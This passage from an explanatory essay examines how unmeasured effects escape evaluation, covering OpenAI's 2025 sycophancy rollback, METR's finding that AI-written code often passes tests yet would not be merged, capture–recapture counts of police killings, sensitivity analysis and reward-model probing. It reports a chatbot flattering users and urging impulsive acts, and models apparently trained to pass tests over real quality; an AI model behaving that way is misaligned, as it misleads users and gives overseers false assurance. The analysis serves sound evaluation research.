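OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which training and evaluation depended on some of the same data. The company trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

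Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts about subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, concentrated on malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. It had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, so the A/B tests partly reused a measure from training.

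OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No release evaluation tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

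OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called "the wrong call". The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

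Newspaper reporting suggests that the internal warning was clearer than OpenAI's account indicates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss the model's sycophancy. The difference matters because a company can test in a day or two whether a model flatters people too much, while a complaint that it feels slightly off is hard to act on.

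The A/B results had obvious advantages in the final decision because they came from users and showed the size and direction of an effect. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return daily to the new version, and the rate of return had become an important measure at the company. The testers had no comparable figure, and no rule allowed them to stop a release based on their impressions. The nuclear planners had similarly compared a well-developed estimate of blast damage with an undeveloped estimate of fire damage.

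Measured gains seem to have affected the rollback too. OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the versions that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y". They also report that the company did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that users come to regret, but not with false beliefs that they never discover. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, to consider an optional early-testing phase, and to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good.

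### What OpenAI measured afterwards

Until then, OpenAI's investigators had looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common such signs were.

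| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users includes only explicit indicators, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

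With 800 million weekly users, the reported 0.07% rate for psychosis and mania is 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million, so 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million if the rate had not changed. The rates are uncertain because the signs are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 unaffected users would produce a rate of 0.03% by itself, almost half the reported rate for psychosis and mania. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress.

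OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in difficult mental-health conversations, then used them both to train the model and to track its performance. On the company's automated test of such conversations, the previous GPT-5 met the guides in 27% of responses and the updated one in 92%, an 89% fall in failures. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses. This gap would be expected if a model improves most on the criteria used to train it, but it is only suggestive because the two results have different baselines and different conversations. The clinicians' judgement was also imperfect, as they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

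OpenAI now tests specifically for these effects. Its emotional-reliance evaluation checks for responses that break its policies on unhealthy dependence, and a separate mental-health evaluation covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, adds a forecast made by replaying past conversations. The company removed the old model's last response from each conversation, had the new model write another, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of all responses. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, which are rates of distressed users.

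In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in simulated conversations where an artificial user pushes the model towards bad answers.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Violations on the self-harm test rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, a newer model, did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on all its safety evaluations and improved on emotional reliance among users under 18.

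OpenAI once had no release tests for these effects and now has several. But the tests score what the model writes, and only following up with users could show whether they were better or worse off a month later. Frequent use of ChatGPT is not a reliable sign of benefit either. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use it more.

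### Code that passes its tests

Automated software tests take few resources to run, so developers of AI models use them heavily for training and evaluation. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automated tests check whether the new code behaves correctly in chosen cases. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and build on it.

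METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with manual review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed the tests. The table gives the share of submissions with each problem.

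| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the core function worked, but little evidence about the other four qualities. Four submissions are too few for precise percentages. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready to merge, a substantial part of the 1.3 hours that maintainers took on average to complete a task.

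For the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or one of five AI models had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its pull requests accepted would score 50%.

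After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their code than when automated tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Some had faults the tests were supposed to catch, such as breaking other parts of the program or not solving the original problem. The tests rarely made the opposite error of failing valid code. Maintainers reviewed failed code for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one.

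The comparison may understate the gap because METR told the maintainers to ignore whether the code came with adequate tests, and inadequate tests were the most common fault in the earlier study among code that had passed. It may also overstate the gap, since the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what AI can do.

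METR suspects that training contributes to the gap, because many developers automatically reward models for code that passes tests. A model then gets no reward for good documentation unless the documentation helps it pass. This is plausible, but neither study compared models trained with and without such rewards. METR suggests that language models could judge the qualities that tests omit. Their judgments would first need to be checked against those of maintainers, because these models could also miss some qualities.

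### More code and slightly more software

A company might also judge a coding tool by how much its programmers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Use of all three generations of tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%.

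The contrast between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is slightly misleading. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because those agents cannot release software. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%. This is still far above 30%, so anyone who evaluated the tools by commits would greatly overestimate how much more software reached users.

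Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to human work that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Even flawless code has to wait for this work, so the missing releases are not evidence of poor quality. A count of releases also can't show whether the average release became better or worse.

Their data on app stores come closer to measuring quality but still don't measure it directly. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. To find out, someone would have to examine the software itself, as METR's maintainers did.

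### Checking a set of evaluations for gaps

Before a release, a developer can look for missing tests by working out which effect each test would detect. The name of a test is a poor guide, so it is better to make the effect worse on purpose and see whether the score falls. The hospital could take 50 good answers from its chatbot, delete the warnings about dangerous symptoms and run its tests on the edited answers. If the scores stay the same, none of its tests detects missing warnings, even if one is called "patient safety".

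The developer then lists effects that matter and writes the tests beside them. A list based on OpenAI's account of April 2025 might begin like this.

| Effect | Check before release |
|---|---|
| Errors in mathematics or code | Offline evaluations |
| Help for malicious users | Safety evaluations that could block release |
| Answers that users dislike | A/B tests |
| Flattery and encouragement of impulsive acts | Impressions of expert testers |
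| Emotional reliance | Research outside the release process |
| Harm to people whom the user discusses | None mentioned |

Hindsight makes the table easier to write, but a developer could have filled in the fourth row by checking each of its published principles against its tests. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

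Effects that nobody has thought of won't be on the list. Replaying real conversations can reveal some of them, because researchers can search the new model's answers for behaviour they did not expect. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes using replay both for this and to make forecasts, which developers can check against real traffic after release. But a replayed conversation ends with the model's answer, so it can't show what the user would have done next.

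Some of the judges should be people who did not design the training signal, such as the maintainers in METR's study or the clinicians in OpenAI's. They need to judge the model's answers without knowing which qualities the developer rewarded. People from the same profession may still share a blind spot, so the hospital should include patients' relatives as well as doctors. Independent judges also need realistic conversations to judge, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real ones, which are private.

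The last step is to decide, before anyone has seen the results, what a qualitative warning can block. Otherwise the people responsible for a launch will decide how much the warning counts just when they have the most reason to dismiss it.

### Whether impressions should be able to stop a release

Informal impressions are noisy. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written solutions they reviewed, although their projects had already accepted every one. If each of ten testers independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a good model, and any one of them can stop the release, they will stop 89% of good models. Someone who opposes a release for other reasons can also always claim that the model feels wrong.

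The same impressions can be much more useful if a release stops only when at least five of the ten testers object. This rule would block about 3% of good models, and 83% of faulty ones if each tester has a 60% chance of noticing a real fault. These figures assume that the testers form their opinions separately, so the developer should collect their verdicts before they discuss the model. A vote also works badly when only one tester, like the nurse who knows about the deaths at home, can recognise a problem.

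A single specific warning could therefore delay a release but not block it. If a tester thinks a new model flatters people, other judges can compare its answers with the old model's on a few hundred prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The comparison would show whether they find more flattery in the new answers, and a tester who merely disliked the release would have little influence on the result. It might take a few days, which seems a reasonable delay for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

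Developers also need rules for conflicting results. In August 2026, OpenAI had one test in which self-harm responses became worse and an online experiment in which they did not. The online experiment is more realistic, but it must be very large to detect a rare failure. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, a million messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model answered 1% of those badly, it would give 5 bad answers, and an increase to 10 could easily be chance. A developer who plans to rely on an online experiment over a failed test should first calculate how many conversations the experiment needs to detect the same decline.

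## Finding unmeasured effects with evidence from outside the record

The invented hospital can't learn from its own record whether early discharge does more harm than late discharge, because the record would look the same either way. It needs outside evidence, which it can gather in three steps. First, it lists the harms that might go uncounted. Then it estimates how common they are by comparing other people's incomplete lists and following up a random sample of patients. Last, it calculates how large the uncounted harm would have to be to change the decision.

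| Method | Input | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | People who run the system or live with its effects | Possible harms, without amounts | Nobody involved thinks of the harm |
| Two lists | Two incomplete lists of the same kind of case | An estimated total | The lists depend on each other, or some cases can't enter either |
| Random follow-up | A random sample and a way to observe outcomes | A rate with a margin of error | The harm is too rare, too late or too thinly spread |
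| Tipping point | The recorded difference between two choices | The size of effect that would reverse the choice | Nobody knows whether the effect is that large |

### Listing what an action might do

An analyst can start by tracing what an action leads to outside the institution. A discharged patient has to climb the stairs at home, take the right tablets and notice if something goes wrong. Someone has to collect the prescription and may miss work to do so. Ward staff see little of this, so the hospital should ask former patients, relatives, community nurses and ambulance crews. An analyst who traced the effects of a nuclear explosion's heat in the same way would have identified fire almost at once.

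Engineers have more structured methods, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes in four steps. First, analysts ask everyone with a stake in the system what they value, and turn each answer into a *loss*, such as loss of life. In the same step they name the *hazards*, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what feedback they get. Third, they look for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Fourth, they write scenarios that explain how those instructions could come about. A short version for the hospital might look like this.

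| Step | Discharge example |
|---|---|
| Losses | A patient dies or becomes seriously ill, wherever this happens; a relative loses income or health |
| Hazard | A patient at home needs care that nobody there can give |
| Control structure | Doctors choose the discharge date; their only feedback is readmission to the same hospital |
| Unsafe instruction | A doctor discharges a patient who lives alone and can't yet manage |
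| Scenario | The patient dies at home, the ward hears nothing, and doctors discharge the next such patient just as early |

Thomas (2024) uses a spacecraft to illustrate the same kind of failure. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, which sets off the touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer registers a landing and shuts off the thruster, and the craft crashes. At the hospital, the misleading signal is the absence of a readmission.

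STPA helps find unmeasured effects because it starts from what people value, whether or not anyone has data on it. But analysts can still omit a loss from their list. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which concerns a form of radiotherapy, lists four losses: harm from treatment, other harm to people, damage to equipment and damage to the department's reputation. One of its hazards is that the treatment fails to improve patients' outcomes or quality of life. The analysis links this hazard only to reputation, apparently because none of the four losses covers patients missing out on a benefit.

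What goes on the list depends on who writes it. The team for *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* consisted of five physicists, one of them a trainee, and two specialists in planning radiation doses, and it asked oncologists and therapists for feedback. Such a group is well placed to foresee a wrong dose, but less likely to think of a patient who loses a job over daily appointments. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design (2025)*, which adapts STPA to machine learning, includes discrimination and political polarisation among the possible losses, but warns that the method takes a lot of expert labour. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them. That should help more with finding overlooked causes of a known loss than with finding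 a loss nobody has named.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Suppose the hospital's analysis suggests that some patients relapse at home and never come back. The ambulance service lists 60 such relapses, local family doctors list 50, and 20 cases are on both lists.

The doctors' list can serve as a test of the ambulance list. Of its 50 cases, the ambulance service also recorded 20, or 40%. If the service recorded the same share of all relapses, its 60 cases are 40% of the total N:

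60 / N = 20 / 50, so N = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

The two lists together name 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different cases, which leaves 60 on neither. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, tagging and releasing some animals, then counting the tags in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, show how to relax this assumption with an odds ratio, θ. It compares the odds of being on the first list for cases on the second list with the odds for cases that are not. Rearranged, their formula gives

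cases on neither list = θ × (first list only × second list only) / both lists.

In the example, this is θ × 40 × 30 / 20, or 60θ.

| Relation between the lists | θ | Cases on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case on one list is less likely to be on the other | 0.5 | 30 | 120 |
| Independent | 1 | 60 | 150 |
| A case on one list is more likely to be on the other | 3 | 180 | 270 |

Positive dependence would arise if family doctors often called the ambulance themselves. The two lists would then overlap more than they would by chance, and the simple formula would underestimate the total. Negative dependence would arise if the lists mainly covered different districts. Analysts can't estimate θ from two lists, because the lists provide three counts and the model has four unknowns. With a third list, they can estimate the dependence between pairs.

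Mistakes in matching also change the estimate. If a clerk fails to recognise 5 of the 20 shared cases, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200.

Some cases have no chance of entering either list. Suppose another 50 patients relapse alone and tell nobody. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 150 when the true total is 200. A larger ambulance list or a more careful clerk wouldn't add these patients to the estimate.

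### Deaths in encounters with the police

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used capture–recapture to test its count of deaths during arrests. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, by Banks, Couzens and Planty, compared the bureau's list of killings by police from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011 with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, which police agencies submit voluntarily.

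| Where the killing appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both lists | 1,681 |
| Bureau's list only | 1,939 |
| FBI list only | 1,704 |
| Neither list (estimated) | 2,103 |
| Total (estimated) | 7,427 |

Each list contained about half of the estimated killings, and 28% were on neither. The simple formula gives 3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681, or about 7,290. The researchers got a slightly higher figure because they made separate estimates for groups defined by age and by race or Hispanic origin, then added them up.

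The lists had no shared names or identity numbers. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers matched cases by police agency, sex and year, then by how closely the date, age and race agreed. When several matches were possible, they chose one at random, and they repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The estimated coverage of the bureau's list varied by less than two percentage points, so chance in the matching had little effect, though wrong agency codes could have had a larger one.

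The total of 7,427 assumes that agencies missing from both lists had no killings. If they had killings at a similar rate to the others, the total would be 9,937. That probably overstates their killings, because agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 killings while those on only one averaged 1.5, and agencies on neither list were probably more like those on only one.

Lum and Ball, statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raise a more serious objection. In 26 states the bureau's programme relied entirely on the media to find killings, and a killing that attracts reporters may also be more likely to reach the FBI. They therefore took values of θ from lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists to compare. In each country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists showed positive dependence. Applying these values to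 the American figures gave a total of about 10,000 killings, with 47% on neither list. By the formula above, that total corresponds to a θ of about 2.4.

This total is close to the bureau's upper estimate of 9,937, but the two don't confirm each other. The bureau's figure allows for silent agencies and Lum and Ball's allows for dependence, so allowing for both would give a higher total. Lists from countries in conflict may also be a poor guide to American record-keeping, so the size of the correction seems much less certain than its direction.

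Some killings may have had little chance of reaching either list. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity (2023)* compares neighbouring American counties and finds 46% more underreported police killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. Officials most often reclassified these deaths as homicides in undetermined circumstances. Death certificates would also be incomplete as a third list. IHME, a health research institute, estimates that they missed 17,100 of 30,800 deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018.

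The Bureau of Justice Statistics suspended its count of arrest-related deaths in 2014 and used a later study to design a better one. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, 2016) describes a search of news reports for deaths, followed by a survey of police agencies and medical examiners. For June to August 2015, the news search found 379 possible deaths of all kinds, and the agencies reported another 48. Two of the 379 people turned out to be alive. According to the bureau's *BJS Releases Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, the news search alone found most killings by police, while the survey helped to find accidents, suicides and natural deaths.

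The U.S. Justice Department never adopted this method nationally. Since late 2019 it has relied on state governments to collect the reports, and it dropped a plan to check them against news sources. In its 2022 report, *Department of Justice Implementation of the Death in Custody Reporting Act*, the department acknowledged that the results got worse. In the 2020 fiscal year, state reports matched only 29% of the deaths in one outside database and 36% of those in another. Twenty-two states reported no arrest-related deaths, although the outside databases found some in each of them.

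### Following up a random sample

Unlike comparing lists, following a random sample of patients can find those who relapse and tell nobody, because the hospital chooses whom to follow before it knows what happened to them. It could draw 300 names at random from everyone discharged early, telephone each household after 30 days and check the state's death register.

The sample has to come from all discharges, since a sample of recorded harms can only show the quality of the records. The Marshall Project's *Why Doesn't the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?* (2025) describes both a check of existing records and a search for missing ones. The journalists drew about 1,000 random entries from the federal file of deaths in custody, and more than three-quarters did not meet the government's minimum standard. Because a sample of entries can't reveal deaths that were never entered,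 they also compared the file with news reports and academic research, and found at least 681 missing deaths.

Finding no harm in a sample doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 patients and no harms, the limit is just under 1%, or 10 per 1,000. This would settle the hospital's choice with reasonable confidence, because if early discharge causes at most 10 unrecorded harms per 1,000, it can't cause 20 more per 1,000 than late discharge.

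A sample that contains harms can also be informative. Among 300 patients discharged early, the hospital should expect 12 harms in world A and 3 in world B. If it knew that one of these worlds was real, it could choose world A when it found seven or more harms and world B otherwise. This rule would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either world, whereas any procedure that used only the record would be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

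Without that knowledge, the hospital would have to follow up both groups and compare them, which takes far more patients. With 300 in each group and the rates of world A, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 per 1,000, so an observed difference of 30 would be compatible with a true difference of 5. The hospital would need about 1,900 patients in each group to reduce the margin to 10. It would also have to account for doctors keeping frailer patients longer.

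Rare harms are even harder to detect. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will be absent from 97% of samples of 300, and the hospital would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Chatbot developers have the same problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 300 weekly users would include none of them 64% of the time.

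Delayed harms occur after the follow-up ends. A telephone call after 30 days can't detect a decline that begins in the third month, however many patients the hospital calls. Diffuse harms may never appear as cases. If early discharges lead to more ambulance calls, everyone else in the city may wait slightly longer for an ambulance. The people harmed are not in the sample, and none of them could trace the delay to the hospital's policy.

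Patients who don't answer can also undermine the result. Suppose the hospital reaches 270 of the 300 and finds no harm. If the other 30 had all died, the rate in the sample would be 10%. That is unlikely, but some patients may not respond because they have died, especially if they lived alone, so the hospital should spend most of its effort tracing those who don't respond.

### Calculating a tipping point

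The hospital may not need a precise rate. Late discharge has 20 more recorded harms per 1,000, so it is better only if Δ, the number of extra unrecorded harms per 1,000 that early discharge causes, is above 20. The hospital can calculate this tipping point before collecting any new data, then ask nurses or check published research to judge whether Δ could plausibly be that large.

The calculation treats every harm as equally bad. If an unrecorded harm is usually a death and a recorded one is usually a few more days in hospital, the tipping point is much lower. If each unrecorded harm counts v times as much as a recorded one, the tipping point is 20/v. The last column shows roughly how many patients the hospital would have to follow after early discharge, without finding any harm, to put the 95% upper limit at the tipping point.

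| Weight of an unrecorded harm (v) | Tipping point per 1,000 | Patients needed with no harm found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 150 |
| 2 | 10 | 300 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,500 |

v expresses how people weigh one harm against another, so no data can supply it. The table shows how much evidence each judgement would require.

American war planners could have used a tipping point without predicting fire precisely. In the earlier invented example, a planner wanted a 90% chance of destroying a target, and one weapon had a 70% chance of doing so by blast. One weapon is enough if fire adds at least 20 percentage points. A physicist's estimate that fire would add 25 to 30 points would have settled the question. A range of 5 to 30 would have left it open, but shown that more research could change the plan.

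Statisticians call the general approach *sensitivity analysis*. It goes back at least to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used it on smoking and lung cancer. Some sceptics suspected that a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop cancer. Cornfield's group showed that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking did not cause the disease, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had a plausible candidate.

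*Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2020) applied sensitivity analysis to algorithms that advise judges on bail. As with the New York cases, nobody knows how defendants would have behaved under a different decision. The usual estimates rely on the assumption that judges saw nothing important that the files omit.

Some figures from an earlier version of the work, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, are enough for a simple tipping point. Among about 165,000 defendants, judges released 69% without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear. Suppose a court is considering releasing everyone and will accept an overall failure rate of up to 20%. If q is the failure rate that the other 31% would have without bail, the policy is acceptable as long as

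0.69 × 15% + 0.31 × q ≤ 20%,

which means that q must be no more than about 31%. The policy fails only if the defendants whom judges required to pay bail are at least twice as risky as those they released. A court can discuss whether this is likely even if it can't observe q.

Jung and colleagues' method assumes each defendant has a hidden characteristic, such as demeanour, that can affect both the judge's decision and the chance of a missed court date. The older approach tries many strengths for this effect and reports the range of results. Their more elaborate method averages over the possible strengths, giving less weight to those that fit the data badly. To test it, they built artificial court data in which they knew every outcome, then hid nearly all the information about each defendant, leaving only age in one version. The method's 95% range still contained the true failure rates in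 all three versions, while estimates that ignored the hidden information could be wrong.

These results depend on the assumed form of the hidden effect. Jung and colleagues say that the observed data alone can't reveal how much hidden information influenced the judges, and that an unreasonable model will give unreliable ranges. Schubert and colleagues' correction for selective testing had a similar limitation.

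The bail method also deals with a missing input, but its outcome, a missed court date, is recorded for each decision the judge actually made. The hospital's records are missing an outcome, so the hospital has to set the range for Δ entirely from outside evidence. A court that wanted to include the effects of jail on defendants' children would have to do the same.

### The costs of measuring more

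Every new measurement gives somebody more work. The United States has nearly 18,000 police agencies, and Jeffrey Sedgwick, a former director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, told The Marshall Project that they respond to requests for data by asking, "What's in it for me?" The Justice Department cited the burden on states when it abandoned its plan to check their reports against the news. The extra work is a reasonable objection to counting everything, but a weaker objection to sampling. The hospital could telephone 300 households for far less than the cost of following every patient, and it can use the tipping point to identify effects too small to justify even a sample.

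Better measurement can also conflict with privacy. Lists are much easier to match if they contain names, but names make a leak more damaging. In late 2024 a government website mistakenly published about 25,000 unredacted records of deaths in custody. The mistake also let The Marshall Project check the file against other sources. A hospital can reduce the risk by having a separate organisation match the lists and return only the counts, which are all the two-list formula uses.

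A new measure may also become a new target. Suppose the hospital adds deaths at home within 30 days to the score used to reward managers or train a model. The managers or the model might reduce the count by keeping patients alive, but also by sending dying patients to a hospice that the measure doesn't cover. The hospital could make that second route harder by training on one source, such as telephone calls, and checking the result against another, such as the death register. It should also keep looking for harms that neither source includes.

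The American law on deaths in custody shows how attaching penalties to a measure can indirectly damage it. In 2014 Congress allowed the Justice Department to cut grants to states that failed to report these deaths. The department concluded that its statistical bureau could no longer collect the data from states, because the bureau's governing law forbids using its data for enforcement. The department gave the work to a grant-making agency instead. The Marshall Project later compared both agencies' files with an independent list of deaths in custody in three states. The bureau's file contained 96% of the names, while the grant-making agency's contained only 62%.

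The decline doesn't show that the threat of a penalty made anyone hide deaths, because the new system also collected reports through state governments instead of directly from jails and prisons, and many states have no power to make local agencies report. The department has never imposed the penalty, which would fall on the states and not the local agencies that hold the information. Critics quoted by The Marshall Project also dispute the legal reasoning, because the original law had a funding condition too.

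Since 2021 a committee in Washington State has reviewed every death in custody, using medical records and information from relatives. When it noticed several suicides at the same place in one prison, the prison service put up a barrier on a second-floor balcony.

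## Inspecting a learned objective and allowing for what it omits

Suppose the invented hospital learns from follow-up calls that patients sent home too early sometimes die at home. It can test directly whether the reward model behind its discharge chatbot takes any account of this danger, because a reward model will score any answer. Harms that nobody has found yet are harder to address, and for those the hospital needs a system that does less damage when its objective leaves something out.

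### Probing a reward model with edited answers

The simplest test compares pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected effect. The hospital takes 100 of its chatbot's answers, adds a warning about dangerous symptoms to a copy of each, and has the reward model score both versions. If the warning raises the score by 0.2 on average, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose the version with the warning 55% of the time.

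That figure means little without a comparison. The hospital should also try adding a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant, such as parking. If this also raises the score by 0.2, the reward model is probably responding to length. An edit that should certainly lower the score, such as adding an insult, checks that the probe works. Adding the warning to answers where it makes no sense tests whether the reward model has learned to favour the words "call an ambulance" in any context.

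A developer would use the same edits to create new training pairs, but they take less work here because no rater has to label them. Someone still has to suspect the effect before writing the edits.

### Listing what moves the score

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find differences within preference datasets. Other researchers have applied them inside a reward model. As a language model processes an answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from the last of these lists, in which single numbers rarely have a clear meaning.

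Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced that list with one that people can read. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through the language model Llama-3, using 50 million text sequences. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it has 65,536 features, of which only the 192 strongest stay active for any one answer. The researchers then removed Llama's later layers and trained what remained on about 80,000 preference pairs. The resulting reward model, SARM, calculates

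score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the answer and wᵢ is its weight. A developer can therefore break any score down into the features that produced it.

GPT-4o described each feature after reading passages that activated it. One feature, labelled as harmful actions and advice, has a negative weight, and another, for calculations and programming, has a positive weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. SARM also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and the best of the 12 other models scored 72.5, so a readable score need not be less accurate.

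The feature descriptions are less precise than the scores. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" was also active on a polite closing line inviting further questions, and the one labelled "derogatory and offensive" was active on a mild joke about Germans and sausages. A developer who read only the labels might conclude that SARM is rewarding ethics when it is partly rewarding politeness.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and look for existing features that separate good answers from bad ones. For each feature they calculate

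μ(chosen) − μ(rejected),

the share of preferred answers in which the feature is active minus the share of rejected answers. They keep the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction among the activations, and a small network learns to score answers from how far they point in these 256 directions.

| Directions used | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
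|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the formula | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
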